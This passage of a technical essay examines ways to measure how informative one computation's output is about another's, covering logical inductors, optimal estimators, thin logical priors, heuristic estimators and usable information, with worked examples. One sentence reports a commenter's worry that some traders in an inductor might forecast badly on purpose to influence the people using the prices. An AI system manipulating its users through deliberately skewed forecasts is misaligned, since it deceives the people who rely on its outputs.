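For large n, the forecasts approach these values, and the expected information about whether prg(n) outputs 0 is about 0.24 bits. On day n the inductor already detects the dependence, although the output of either program may not be available until much later. For long families of similar computations, this is close to what Benson-Tilsen wanted from P.

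The result depends on the price of the condition staying well above zero. The theorems limit the errors in the prices, but dividing by a small price magnifies those errors. Suppose each price may be wrong by 0.01 and the true conditional probability is 100%. If the condition has a probability of 0.2, the calculated value will still be above 90%, but if the condition has a probability of 0.01, the calculated value may be anything. Very early on, the inductor can price "A and B" at 12 cents and B at 1 cent, which gives a conditional probability of 1,200%, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap the ratio at 1. In the squaring puzzle, X prints a number of several hundred digits. Before anyone computes it, each possible output should have a price close to zero, so we can't use the theorems to work out what the inductor would forecast for Y after learning X.

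Logical inductors also change the result of the exclusive-or example. Take a sequence of unrelated pairs Xₙ and Yₙ, and let Zₙ be 1 when their outputs differ. If all four combinations of outputs look equally frequent to efficient traders, the inductor eventually prices each at about 25 cents. Its forecast for Zₙ is then about 50% whether or not we condition on Yₙ, so Yₙ carries almost no information about Zₙ, which is Shannon's answer. Benson-Tilsen's predictor gave a different answer because it could use the time saved on Y to work on X. Conditioning an inductor only divides prices it has already set, and Garrabrant and colleagues note that there is no obvious way to direct its computation towards a chosen question.

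### What becomes of a single pair

Consider one fixed pair of programs, where X outputs x and Y outputs y*. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every sentence converges to a limit. If a price kept moving between, say, 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. They also prove that the limiting prices are coherent, with every provable sentence at $1 and every refutable one at $0.

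The prices of "X outputs x", "Y outputs y*" and the two together therefore all approach $1. So does the forecast for y* after conditioning on x, since it is the ratio of two of these prices. In the limit, then, an inductor is an omniscient predictor, and the drop in entropy, the total variation and the gain for the true output all go to zero, even if Y runs an exact copy of X. The KL divergence may not, because it can be infinite if the price of a false output reaches exactly zero too early.

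Any useful information about the pair must therefore come from early prices, which the criterion does not constrain. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, such as setting every price to zero on day 23, leaves it a logical inductor. Because the dependence between X and Y goes to zero, it stays below any fixed threshold, such as a total variation of 0.01, after some day. Before that day, the dependence could differ greatly between logical inductors. Under one, X could provide one bit of information about Y for the first million days, while under another the dependence never exceeded the threshold.

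The theorem on conditioning leads to the same conclusion. If we condition a logical inductor on a sentence, the resulting prices form a logical inductor for the original axioms with that sentence added. When the sentence is "X outputs x", the axioms already imply it, so adding it makes no difference to what they imply. The forecasts before and after learning X therefore come from two logical inductors over the same theory, and every general theorem about inductors applies equally to both. Logical information is the difference between them, which none of these theorems determines. (The theorem also allows a new condition every day, but only if an efficient program can list the conditions. This excludes a list of the outputs of ever harder computations.)

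The guarantee is empty when the condition is a false statement about X's output. Once the deductive process refutes the condition, no world remains in which to value the traders' holdings, so any prices satisfy the criterion. When the condition's price is exactly zero, Garrabrant and colleagues define the conditional probability of every sentence as 1, including both "Y outputs 0" and "Y outputs 1". They compare this with Fermat's Last Theorem. If you had asked a mathematician in 1993 what would follow if the theorem were false, they would have mentioned non-modular elliptic curves, but once there is a proof, logic allows the answer that 1 = 2. An inductor's prices before the condition is refuted might well support answers like the mathematician's, but Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that they do.

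### Are there any guarantees for a given day?

It would help to know how quickly the early prices become reasonable. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable rule can take any provable sentence and any level below $1 and give a day after which the sentence's price stays above that level. Such a rule would let us decide whether any given sentence is provable. We would search for a proof and, at the same time, for a price that was below some level after the day the rule gave for it. One of the two searches would always succeed, but no algorithm can decide provability. The result concerns rules that work for every provable sentence, so it doesn't exclude a rule only for sentences about programs with known running times. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how an inductor's running time relates in general to its speed of convergence.

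The particular algorithm they constructed does satisfy a bound on any given day. The combined traders never gain more than $1, and the other traders' possible losses, after weighting, come to at most $2, so the kth trader, with a budget of b dollars, can never be ahead by more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the tenth trader with a budget of $1, this is $6,144. If that trader gains 50 cents from each bad price, it can find at most about 12,000 of them. For the hundredth trader, the limit is about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars, which is too high to offer any practical protection. The bound also limits only the number of bad prices, and the price of Y could be one of them.

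A trader's number depends on the order in which the programs are listed, so the early prices reflect an arbitrary choice. Using an inductor therefore doesn't settle which predictor P should be. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents logical induction through the 2016 criterion, under which traders with bounded risk can't make unbounded profits. To be useful for logical information, a guarantee would have to limit the error in the forecast for Y on a particular day, both before and after conditioning on X.

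### The best efficient forecast for a class of questions

We could avoid waiting for a market to learn by defining the best forecast directly. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, begins with a car's number plate, 7614829. A friend offers odds of 10 to 1 that the number is composite. You can't factorise it in your head, but you can see that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it. About one in sixteen numbers of this size is prime, and excluding multiples of 2, 3 and 5 raises the chance to over 20%, so you accept the bet. (You lose, because the number is 271 × 28,099.)

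To say what makes such a forecast good, Kosoy considers a yes-or-no problem together with a probability distribution over questions of each size k. Let f(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator P is a program that makes a forecast P(k, x) in a number of steps polynomial in k. It is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time estimator Q,

E[(P(k, x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(k, x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

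where E is the average over questions of size k and ε(k) is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or any other such fraction. P may often be wrong, as long as no efficient rival is noticeably better on average. If efficient programs can't guess a certain bit noticeably better than chance, an optimal estimator can simply answer 1/2 every time. Kosoy shows how to build such problems from one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The 50% forecast in the squaring puzzle was an assumption of the same kind.

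The definition leaves optimal estimators little room to disagree across the whole class of questions. Suppose two optimal estimators forecast 0.3 and 0.5 for the same question. Whatever the answer is, the squared error of their average, 0.4, is 0.01 less than the average of their two squared errors. In general, the reduction is a quarter of the squared difference between the forecasts. If two estimators often disagreed by a noticeable amount, a program that averaged them would beat at least one of them, so that one would not be optimal. Kosoy describes optimal estimators as unique up to a certain equivalence for this kind of problem.

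They also behave much like probabilities. There are two ways to estimate the chance that a question in class M also belongs to class L. One is to divide the estimated probability that it belongs to both classes by the estimated probability that it belongs to M. The other is to find the best estimator on questions from M alone. Kosoy proves that the two methods agree, provided that M isn't too rare.

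Finding an optimal estimator usually requires a proof that no efficient program does better. But Kosoy shows that, with a suitable allowance for error, an optimal estimator exists whenever someone can efficiently generate random questions along with roughly correct answers. Alice can do this for squaring puzzles because she chooses p and q herself. The estimator generates a batch of solved examples, runs every program up to a certain length on them for a limited time, and answers the new question using the program with the smallest total squared error on the examples.

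This suggests measuring dependence for a class of pairs by comparing the smallest average error an efficient program can achieve on Y with and without X's output included in each question. If the best forecast is 50% without X and certain with X, the average squared error falls from 0.25 to 0. The choice of optimal estimator changes this difference only negligibly, so the measure removes much of the arbitrariness in choosing P.

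The measure is coarse, however, because "polynomial" covers a wide range of computing times. In the earlier puzzle, X saved 600,000 of the million squarings. If the number of squarings grows as a fixed power of k, an efficient program can compute Y without X, so X scores zero. If it grows as 2ᵏ and X supplies the result after 60% of them, the remaining squarings still take too long, and X again scores zero if the last bit stays unpredictable. X counts only if it makes an infeasible computation feasible. Logical inductors have a similar limitation, since their guarantees don't distinguish one polynomial amount of computing time from another.

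The definition fails for a single X and a single Y because it makes the dependence between them either arbitrary or zero, as it was for logical inductors. Suppose the questions of size k are 2ᵏ equally likely numbers. The forecast for any one number then affects the average error by at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is negligible, so an estimator could give that number any forecast and still be optimal. If one fixed question keeps a constant share of the probability, say 1%, as k grows, a rival program can store its answer. An optimal estimator's forecast must then approach the right answer, so X can add nothing to it.

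### Learning a digit that nobody added

Even if we could trust an inductor's early prices, we would have trouble controlling what information they reflect. Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* illustrates this with universal Garrabrant inductors, a variant that makes no explicit reference to logic. Suppose we condition one on a short initial stretch of data, just long enough to define pi and identify a distant binary digit. At best, an early state gives each value of the digit a probability of about 1/2, because the inductor has not had time to compute it. A much later state, conditioned on the same data, gives one value a probability close to 1.

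The price moved because a trader calculated the digit and bet on the result, not because anyone added the digit to the data. A trader that has made money by calculating earlier digits has more to bet on this one, so its influence grows with its success. The final prices combine the bets of a huge number of traders but don't record the calculations behind them. Benson-Tilsen describes this as learning "behind the scenes".

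The definition of logical information assumes that we can control what information P has by choosing the contents of K. But a logical inductor's forecast may reflect X's output, or Y's, even when X's output is not in K, because some trader has calculated it. As with an omniscient predictor, deleting the sentence that states X's output from K would not then remove that information from the forecast.

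Benson-Tilsen also points out that once a computation has returned 0, we can't use the inductor's later state to get a reasonable estimate of the probabilities the inductor would have assigned if the result had been 1. Conditioning on the wrong result means dividing by a probability close to zero, and the traders have already adjusted the other probabilities in response to the right result.

We could save a copy of the early state and use that. In that state, both values of the digit have a price near 50 cents, so we can condition on either. But the early state lacks everything else the traders have learned since, perhaps including the fact that the digit is relevant to Y. Choosing too small a budget causes the same problem. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post also worries that some traders might pursue their own goals and forecast badly to influence the people who use the prices. The commenter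 therefore would not trust an inductor's judgement at finite times, even if it had run long enough to learn every logical fact that people know.

The measure requires a state that becomes better at using X's output without also learning what that output is. Benson-Tilsen calls one version of this a thin logical prior and poses it as an open problem.

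## Can a predictor use a growing knowledge base without working out the answer itself?

A predictor with a budget has a similar difficulty when its knowledge base grows. So far, P has read K without using any steps. In practice, reading K takes steps, so a longer K requires a larger budget even if X and Y stay the same. Benson-Tilsen points out that P will eventually have enough steps to compute Y directly, and will then judge nothing informative about Y. He calls this "dependence on irrelevant knowledge" and thinks it is a serious problem. The calculations below and the tests of possible repairs are original except where credited to an author.

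### How reading hides a dependence

In the squaring puzzle, Y takes 1,000,000 squarings and X supplies the result after 600,000 of them. Suppose K also contains m entries unrelated to Y, each of which takes one step to read, and X's output comes after all of them. P then needs m steps to reach X's output and another 400,000 to finish the squarings, whereas computing Y from scratch takes 1,000,000 steps and doesn't require reading K.

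| Irrelevant entries, m | Steps needed with X | Steps needed without X | Budgets at which X is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | 600,000 |
| 200,000 | 600,000 | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |
| 400,000 | 800,000 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| 599,999 | 999,999 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 600,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

Once K contains 600,000 irrelevant entries, the predictor cannot detect at any budget that Y depends on X. This limit equals the number of squarings that X saves, so it is lower for outputs that save less work. For example, the result after 10,000 squarings is informative only while K has fewer than 10,000 irrelevant entries.

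The dependence weakens more gradually if X's output is equally likely to be anywhere in K. With a budget of 999,999, P can read 599,999 irrelevant entries and still have time for the last 400,000 squarings. If K has 1.2 million irrelevant entries, P finds X's output soon enough in about half of cases, so X provides about half a bit on average. With 60 million irrelevant entries, the average falls to 0.01 bits, and no other budget gives a higher average.

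We could give P two separate allowances, such as m steps for reading and 500,000 for thinking. If reading only means copying K into memory, P still has to find the useful entry among all the others when it starts to think. If reading includes judging whether each entry matters to Y, P may have to do real calculations, because an output can be relevant without looking relevant. P could then use its reading allowance for squarings.

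### When the budget grows with K

Suppose we set the budget at m + 500,000. Let W be the result after 200,000 squarings, and let it be the oldest entry in K, so that P reads it first. P needs 800,000 more squarings to get from W to Y. When K has no irrelevant entries, P has only 500,000 steps, so W scores zero. With 300,000 irrelevant entries, P has 800,000 steps. It can now read W, ignore the rest of K and finish computing Y, so W scores 1 bit. With 500,000 irrelevant entries, P can compute Y without W, and the score returns to zero.

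W's score has risen and fallen although nobody has learned anything relevant to Y. Someone who tested W only early on would record it as unrelated to Y.

The growing budget can also make an irrelevant entry look informative. The 300,000th entry raises the budget from 799,999 to 800,000, just enough for P to finish computing Y from W. Adding it to K moves P's forecast for Y from 50% to certainty, so the entry scores 1 bit, even if it is the output of a program that sorts names. We can prevent this by using the same budget for both runs of P, but W's score will still depend on how much unrelated material K contains.

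### The cost of finding X

X's output may also arrive without a clear label, as in Benson-Tilsen's scheme for comparing parts of world-models, where a program called a pointer picks out a part's bits from the record of a longer run. A long pointer may take many steps to understand. If understanding it takes d steps, P needs m + d + 400,000 steps to use X, so a pointer with d = 600,000 keeps P from detecting the dependence even if K is otherwise empty.

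Benson-Tilsen gives the example of a chair somewhere in a large model of the world. For most such chairs, he expects that P could answer any question about the chair more easily by direct calculation than by recognising what the pointer leads to. He is less worried about difficult calculations inside the model. Suppose a program runs a very complicated calculation and then either halts or simulates a chair, depending on the result. P may be unable to predict which will happen, but it can identify the two possibilities. If the bits that P receives start to look like a chair, it can use the rest.

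Someone also has to choose the bits. There are about 3 × 10^53 ways to pick ten bits from a record of a million, which is too many to try.

A pointer could also compute Y itself and then select a bit that matches the answer, regardless of what the record is about. To prevent this, Benson-Tilsen would add the values of the selected bits to K, but not the result of the program that selected them. P might still learn something from which bits it was shown, and he doubts that a good predictor would ignore this.

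### Would an index help?

Benson-Tilsen mentions that clever preprocessing of K might avoid the reading problem, but he doesn't describe a method. The obvious one is to sort K in advance, grouping all programs that repeatedly square the same number a modulo the same n and ordering each group by the number of squarings. P could then find the most advanced result by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 20 steps for a million entries and 30 for a billion. With a million entries, X would be informative from about 400,020 steps up to 1,000,000, which is almost the whole original range.

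This works only if X's code shows how X is related to Y. If somebody disguises X's squarings, an index sorted by code will put X somewhere else, and P will have to search for it again. The index could instead group programs by what they compute, but its builder would then have to work out which computations are related, which is what the measure was supposed to determine.

An indexer with plenty of time could also do P's work, for example by extending every sequence of squarings in K and storing the later results. After a million squarings it would have Y's output. P could then look that up in a few steps, so X would be uninformative at almost every budget. To prevent this, we would have to count the indexer's squarings towards P's budget or forbid them.

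An indexer that can only rearrange entries could still reveal Y's output by putting two entries in one order if Y prints 1 and in the other order if Y prints 0. Choosing the indexer before Y and forbidding it to calculate would prevent this, but the indexer would then find only relations that are visible in the code.

### Thinking longer without learning more

A more ambitious solution would let P compute for any length of time without learning facts that nobody gave it. Benson-Tilsen's thin logical prior would have this property. He wants it for agents that use their earlier beliefs to choose policies, but it would also help here, because P could process a K of any length without learning Y.

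His main requirement is that computing the prior more precisely should not make it incorporate new logical facts. A prior incorporates a fact, such as the value of a distant digit of pi, when it starts to penalise worlds where that fact is false. Facts built in at the start are acceptable. He would also consider a weaker version that is updateless enough for the resulting agent to be stable.

To be useful, the prior must still represent, in some sense, what different policies would lead to, and be able to use the results of computations, however much computing time becomes available. Without these requirements, a prior that gives every sentence a probability of 50% forever would be good enough.

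Benson-Tilsen suggests several mathematical forms. The simplest is Δ(2^ω), the set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. If we number the sentences of a language, each sequence gives every sentence a truth value and so describes a world. We might allow only worlds that respect "and", "or" and "not". We might also require that the time to calculate a probability be some reasonable function of the length of the list of results it concerns.

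A more general form is Obs → Δ(2^ω), a function that takes a finite list of results, o, and returns a distribution, P[o]. Suppose that for all sentences φ and ψ it obeys the rule

P[o ∪ {ψ}](φ) = P[o](φ ∧ ψ) / P[o](ψ).

Adding ψ to the list then has the same effect as conditioning on it, and the function is equivalent to a single prior. But the function does not have to follow this rule. If it doesn't, P[o](φ) is its best estimate of whether φ would be true if the computations behaved as o specifies. Benson-Tilsen also considers keeping known facts separate from suppositions, and replacing Δ(2^ω) with Act → Δ(2^ω), which gives a separate distribution for each action the agent might take.

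The predictor in the definition of logical information already has the second form, because P(Y|K) takes a list of outputs and returns a forecast that doesn't have to come from conditioning. A thin P would differ only in how it used extra time.

The squaring puzzle shows why this is hard to arrange. Without X, a thin P should leave Y at 50% however long it runs. When somebody adds X's output, P should become certain of Y, but that takes another 400,000 squarings, and nobody added their results. A strict ban on new facts would therefore leave Y at 50% and give X a score of zero. If we relax the ban to allow those squarings, we need a reason why P can't also do the first 600,000, and Benson-Tilsen's requirements don't provide one.

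He compares the problem with one that ordinary probability theory can solve. If we know some facts about a situation and want to assume nothing else, we can choose the distribution with the highest entropy that fits those facts. A thin prior would do the same for the results of computations. But maximising entropy doesn't determine which consequences of those results to include. If we allow every world that follows the rules of "and", "or" and "not", the highest-entropy distribution treats "X outputs x" and "Y outputs 1" as unrelated. If we allow only worlds that follow the rules of arithmetic, Y has the same output in every allowed world, so P gives that output probability 1.

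Benson-Tilsen contrasts a thin prior with a small one. A small prior is a finite state of belief that an agent computes once and uses to decide which computations to run next, and the results determine what it does after that. Such an agent is probably stable, but only trivially, because all we can say is that it does whatever seemed best at one particular moment. He hopes that a thin prior could keep serving as the agent's beliefs, so that people could say something more specific about its behaviour. A small prior would still qualify if it contained enough information for the agent to learn from later computations and people understood it well enough. The saved early state of a logical inductor is small, but it may not contain the information that X is related to Y.

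The request may not make sense. Benson-Tilsen asks "how can you meta-think without doing any actual thinking?" He suspects that beliefs about what would follow from a false supposition are partly subjective, as probabilities and values are. If so, whether a thin prior is good might depend on human judgement as well as mathematics. A commenter agrees, but feels there ought to be a solution if the prior only has to avoid being actively bad, rather than be correct. Even this lower standard would be useful for logical information if different acceptable priors gave X similar scores.

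### Estimates from a list of arguments

Another approach is to have someone list the calculations that P may use. *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, by Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), proposes estimators that work this way. They wrote it at the Alignment Research Center and eventually want to analyse machine-learning systems, but their question is about mathematics in general.

The idea of a heuristic estimator starts from the proof verifier, a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and checks whether the proof is valid. Without a valid proof or disproof, the verifier returns no verdict. A heuristic estimator takes a quantity and a list of arguments, and always returns a best guess in light of those arguments, even if the list is empty.

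The estimator uses the presumption of independence to make guesses from incomplete information. If it has probabilities for two events but no argument connecting them, it multiplies the probabilities to estimate the chance that both happen. Terence Tao described the same principle in 2012, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls his account perhaps the closest other work on formalising such estimates.

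Prime numbers show how an argument can overturn the presumption of independence. A number near N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, so for x near N, the presumption gives a probability of about 1/(ln N)² that x and x + 2 are both prime. It gives the same probability for x and x + 1. But one of these must be even, and no even number above 2 is prime. This argument lowers the estimate to zero for x > 2.

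Christiano and colleagues also give a small circuit for which the presumption gives 30/64 when the true probability is 2/8. The following circuit reproduces their figures. Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be random bits:

- S is 1 if z₁ and z₃ differ.
- A is 1 if S is 1 and at least one of z₁ and z₂ is 1.
- B is 1 if S is 1 and at least one of z₂ and z₃ is 1.
- The circuit outputs 1 if A and B differ.

With no arguments, the estimator gives S a probability of 1/2 and each "at least one" condition a probability of 3/4. It multiplies these to get 3/8 for A and for B. It then treats A and B as independent, which gives a probability of 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64 that they differ.

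Now suppose somebody points out that A and B both use S. If S is 0, both are 0 and the output is 0. If S is 1, each is 1 with probability 3/4, and if they are otherwise independent they differ with probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8. Since S is 1 half the time, the new estimate is 3/16. Suppose somebody then adds that when S is 1, exactly one of z₁ and z₃ is 1. Then, when S is 1, A and B differ exactly when z₂ is 0, so the estimate becomes 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which is correct.

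| Arguments on the list | Estimated probability that the output is 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 30/64 |
| A and B both use S | 12/64 |
| The same, and exactly one of z₁ and z₃ is 1 when S is 1 | 16/64 |

The first argument improves the estimate but overshoots. Christiano and colleagues accept that a valid argument can even make an estimate worse. Suppose we want to estimate the sum of three unknown numbers, each either 1 or −1. The default estimate is 0. A proof that one number is 1 raises the estimate to 1, but if the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1.

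### Does the list solve the reading problem?

We could measure how informative X is about Y by comparing the estimates for Y before and after adding an argument that X outputs x. Suppose the list already contains a calculation showing that Y prints 1 if the result after 600,000 squarings is x. This calculation alone leaves the estimated probability that Y prints 1 at about 50%, because x is only one of a huge number of possible results. Adding the argument that X outputs x raises the estimate to 100%.

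Adding m irrelevant arguments to the list gives the estimator more to read and more time to read it, but it can't use that time to do the first 600,000 squarings, because those squarings aren't on the list. X would remain informative however large m became, so an estimator that worked like this would solve the reading problem.

Somebody would still have to choose the list. X scores zero if the list leaves out the calculation that leads from x to Y. X also scores zero if the list contains a proof of Y's output, because Christiano and colleagues require an estimator to respect proofs. For instance, if the list contains a proof that a quantity is at least 0, the estimate must be at least 0, whatever else is on the list. X therefore still gets the zero it gets under omniscience, but only after somebody has supplied the proof.

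Christiano and colleagues tentatively suggest a way to score explanations that might help to exclude such proofs. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the explanation gives to the fact, minus the explanation's length. A proof that checks every possible case would be valid but score poorly. The researchers don't think this exact formula is reasonable, and it would exclude too much here. Raising the probability of Y from 50% to 100% gains only 1 bit, which is less than the length of any useful argument.

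Christiano and colleagues also want an estimate to stay the same when somebody adds an irrelevant argument. The growing budget broke this rule when the 300,000th irrelevant entry changed the forecast for Y. But they state the rule only informally. Making it precise would require saying which arguments are irrelevant to a quantity, which is close to the question that logical information was meant to answer.

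People can also mislead the predictor by choosing which arguments to present. Someone who wants a high estimate for a long sum can present only its positive terms, and letting an opponent reply doesn't always help. Suppose a third of the terms have numerator 2 and the rest have numerator −1, with denominators that grow along the sum. Each argument for a high total then moves the estimate further than an argument for a low one, and in Christiano and colleagues' example the estimate rises without limit although the true sum is finite.

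These estimators can't correct for this because they have no beliefs about how the arguments were selected. Benson-Tilsen's safeguard against cheating pointers needs a predictor that ignores how its evidence was selected. He doubts that such a predictor would be good, and this example supports his doubt.

In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all their requirements. One algorithm they tried goes through a circuit of additions and multiplications gate by gate. Each argument names pairs of intermediate values, and the algorithm tracks how strongly the two values in each pair vary together. It treats all other pairs as unrelated. Its running time is proportional to the size of the circuit plus the number of named pairs, so an irrelevant pair adds a little time and does no other harm.

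This method can give impossible answers. Suppose U, V and R each have an average of 0 and an average square of 1, and the averages of UV and VR are both 0.9. If nobody has named the pair U and R, the algorithm takes the average of UR to be 0. Its estimate for the average of (U − 2V + R)² is then 1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2, but a square can't be negative. Guessing 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the missing average gives 0.42 instead. Christiano and colleagues can repair the method for pairs, but this makes it moderately slower. For relations among larger groups of values, they know of no repair that avoids an exponential slowdown.

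The algorithm has a more basic problem when every input to the program is a known constant. The estimate at each gate is then exact, so going through the gates amounts to running the program. Given a circuit for Y with its real starting number, the algorithm would produce Y's output without any arguments.

### Estimating what a longer list would show

An ideal estimator is meant to use the arguments it receives rather than find its own, according to *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024). It must estimate the constant 2 as 2, but without an argument it need not estimate 2 × 2 as 4.

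The main example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on through √120. Each digit has an expected value of 4.5 when nothing is known about it, so the initial estimate for the sum is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. Once the list contains proofs for all twenty digits, the estimate equals the true sum, 78. Until its proof is added, each digit counts as 4.5, even though a computer could find it almost instantly.

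Christiano and colleagues add a requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. They write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y from a set of arguments Π. If Π′ is a smaller set contained in Π, they want

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In iterated estimation, an estimator predicts its own later estimate. Suppose it knows only the first digit and estimates 90.5. If asked what its estimate will be after it learns the second digit, it should answer 90.5, although that estimate will in fact be 90. This resembles the rule that a coherent predictor's expected future forecast equals its present one. The question mentions the proof about the second digit, but the estimator must not use that proof until it is on the list. A thin prior would need the same separation between mentioning a proof and using it.

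However, an estimator could satisfy the equation just by checking whether the question has the form G(Y | Π) and, if so, returning G(Y | Π′). Christiano and colleagues want the property to follow from how the estimator handles questions in general. They also find the equation hard to use in a search for estimators, since even its simplest cases include the estimator's own code.

Christiano and colleagues therefore try replacing the outer estimate with an average over a known class of questions. The errors should average zero and be uncorrelated with the output of some simple formula for predicting Y. In this version, an argument is a program that the estimator runs on each question. This raises the reading problem again, because a long enough program could make the estimator compute Y exactly. They prevent this by requiring the program's running time to be polynomial in the simple formula's.

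That limit is too loose to help with a single pair like the one in the squaring puzzle. If the formula takes 1,000 steps, a limit of 1,000 squared allows a million steps, which is enough to compute Y.

Combining the arguments may take even more computation than reading them. One natural method is linear regression, which weights each argument's estimate according to its correlations with the other estimates and with the truth. With 600,000 arguments, there are about 180 billion pairs to correlate. Christiano and colleagues prove that for one family of problems, calculating a single pair's correlation can be as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, a task with no known efficient method. They conclude that averaging over a class of questions is unlikely to give the definition they want, and in 2024 they left open whether some other version of the requirement would.

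In the squaring example, we assumed that P needs one step for each entry in K. If P also has to work out how each new entry relates to the ones it already has, it could need far more steps, and a much shorter K would then be enough to hide the dependence.

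## Do other measures of dependence avoid the problem?

Logical information needs a predictor that does not know what Y prints, and keeping a predictor ignorant has proved difficult. Some other ways to tell whether two things are related need no such predictor. For each alternative, we ask whether it still detects that Y depends on X when somebody already knows what both programs print, and whether it works for a single fixed pair of programs, which take no input and print the same thing every time. The worked examples below and the answers to these questions are original except where an author is named.

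### Usable information

Shannon's mutual information doesn't account for how hard it is to work out one thing from another. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but anyone else would learn almost nothing from them.

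Xu and colleagues therefore restrict the observer to a family V of forecasting rules, such as all the rules that a certain kind of neural network can represent. Each rule looks at X and returns a probability for every possible value of Y. Its surprise, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it gave to Y's true value, which is 0 for certainty and 1 for a probability of one half. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise that any rule in V can achieve, and H_V(Y) is the lowest average without seeing X. The usable information from X to Y is the difference:

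I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

The family V must also satisfy a condition called optional ignorance. If a rule in V makes a forecast for some value of X, V must also contain a rule that makes that same forecast whatever X is. A forecaster can then always ignore X, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

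A calculation can increase the usable information in data, but it can't make the data more informative under Shannon's measure. Suppose X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, that Y = X², and that V contains only straight-line predictions. A straight line can't use X, because Y is the same for −1 and 1. If somebody squares X first, a straight line predicts Y perfectly. Decrypting a message helps its reader in the same way. This behavior is close to what Benson-Tilsen wanted from his measure.

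Usable information also depends on direction. If h is a one-way function and V contains the rules that run in polynomial time, X predicts h(X) better than h(X) predicts X. Xu and colleagues state this without a proof. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for one-way functions that map n-bit strings to n-bit strings, with no two inputs sharing an output. Anyone who has the input can compute the output, so the output carries no surprise. When predicting the input from the output, a forecaster who gave the true input a noticeable probability could reverse h by drawing a guess at random from the forecast. If no efficient program reverses h more than once in a million attempts, the average surprise is at least log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits.

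Twenty bits may be a small part of the total. The function h can still be one-way if it copies the first half of its input into its output and scrambles only the rest. Xu and colleagues' claim that the forward information is much greater than the backward information therefore holds only for functions that hide most of their input.

One of Xu and colleagues' experiments comes close to the problem of omniscience. They used 10,000 videos of two moving handwritten digits, each 20 frames long. With an image-predicting network as V, they measured the usable information between frames and joined the frames into the tree with the highest total usable information. When the digits moved partly at random, the tree put the frames in the right order. They then made videos in which the digits moved by a fixed rule. Any frame now determined all the others, so Shannon's measure gave every pair the same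 score and could not be used to order them. Usable information still recovered the order of frames less than nine apart, though the scores were more erratic.

The result depends on the choice of V. Xu and colleagues also examined methods that try to remove a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from data about people. On three standard datasets, the methods hid the attribute well from the kind of network they had been trained against, but other networks could still extract it. A dependence that is absent for one family of forecasters may be present for another, just as the amount of logical information can vary with the predictor.

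### A class of cases

For a fixed pair of programs, where X always prints x and Y always prints y*, the usable information is zero for every family V, however weak its rules. Optional ignorance guarantees that some rule in V makes the same forecast without seeing x as the best rule makes when it sees x. In most families, the best rule gives y* a probability of 1, as the best predictor within a budget did.

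*Mecha-nudges for Machines* describes a version for single cases, called pointwise usable information. We find the best rules for a whole class of cases, one with X and one without, and then compare the surprise under each in the case that interests us. This gives a single pair a score, but it depends on the class. Suppose X and Y both print 1, and each prints 0 and 1 equally often across the class.

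| How Y relates to X across the class | Forecast for Y = 1 without X | Forecast after seeing X = 1 | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y always equals X | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Y is unrelated to X | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Y differs from X nine times in ten | 0.5 | 0.1 | −2.3 |

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that a negative score means the model would have done better by ignoring the input. Somebody still has to decide which class a pair of fixed programs belongs to, and the programs' outputs don't determine it.

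Over a class of cases, X can carry usable information about Y even for a forecaster with unlimited computing power, because the forecaster doesn't know which case it faces. Once the forecaster fully knows the case, X carries none. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a conditional version, which measures how much usable information one variable adds to another that the forecaster already has. If the forecaster already has Y's program and its input, and V contains a rule that can run the program, X adds no usable information about Y.

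### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues want to know what a learner with limited computing power can get out of a set of data. They consider programs that assign probabilities to the data within T steps, and look for the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits, X here stands for the data, and E is the average over the data that might occur. The length of the best program is the epiplexity, S_T(X), and its average surprise is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X). Epiplexity is meant to capture structure, and time-bounded entropy whatever looks random.

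A million coin tosses have a million bits of entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can give every toss a probability of one half. A secure random-number generator that stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits gives nearly the same result, although its output has only 256 bits of Shannon entropy. An observer who can't break the generator can do no better than treat its output as coin tosses.

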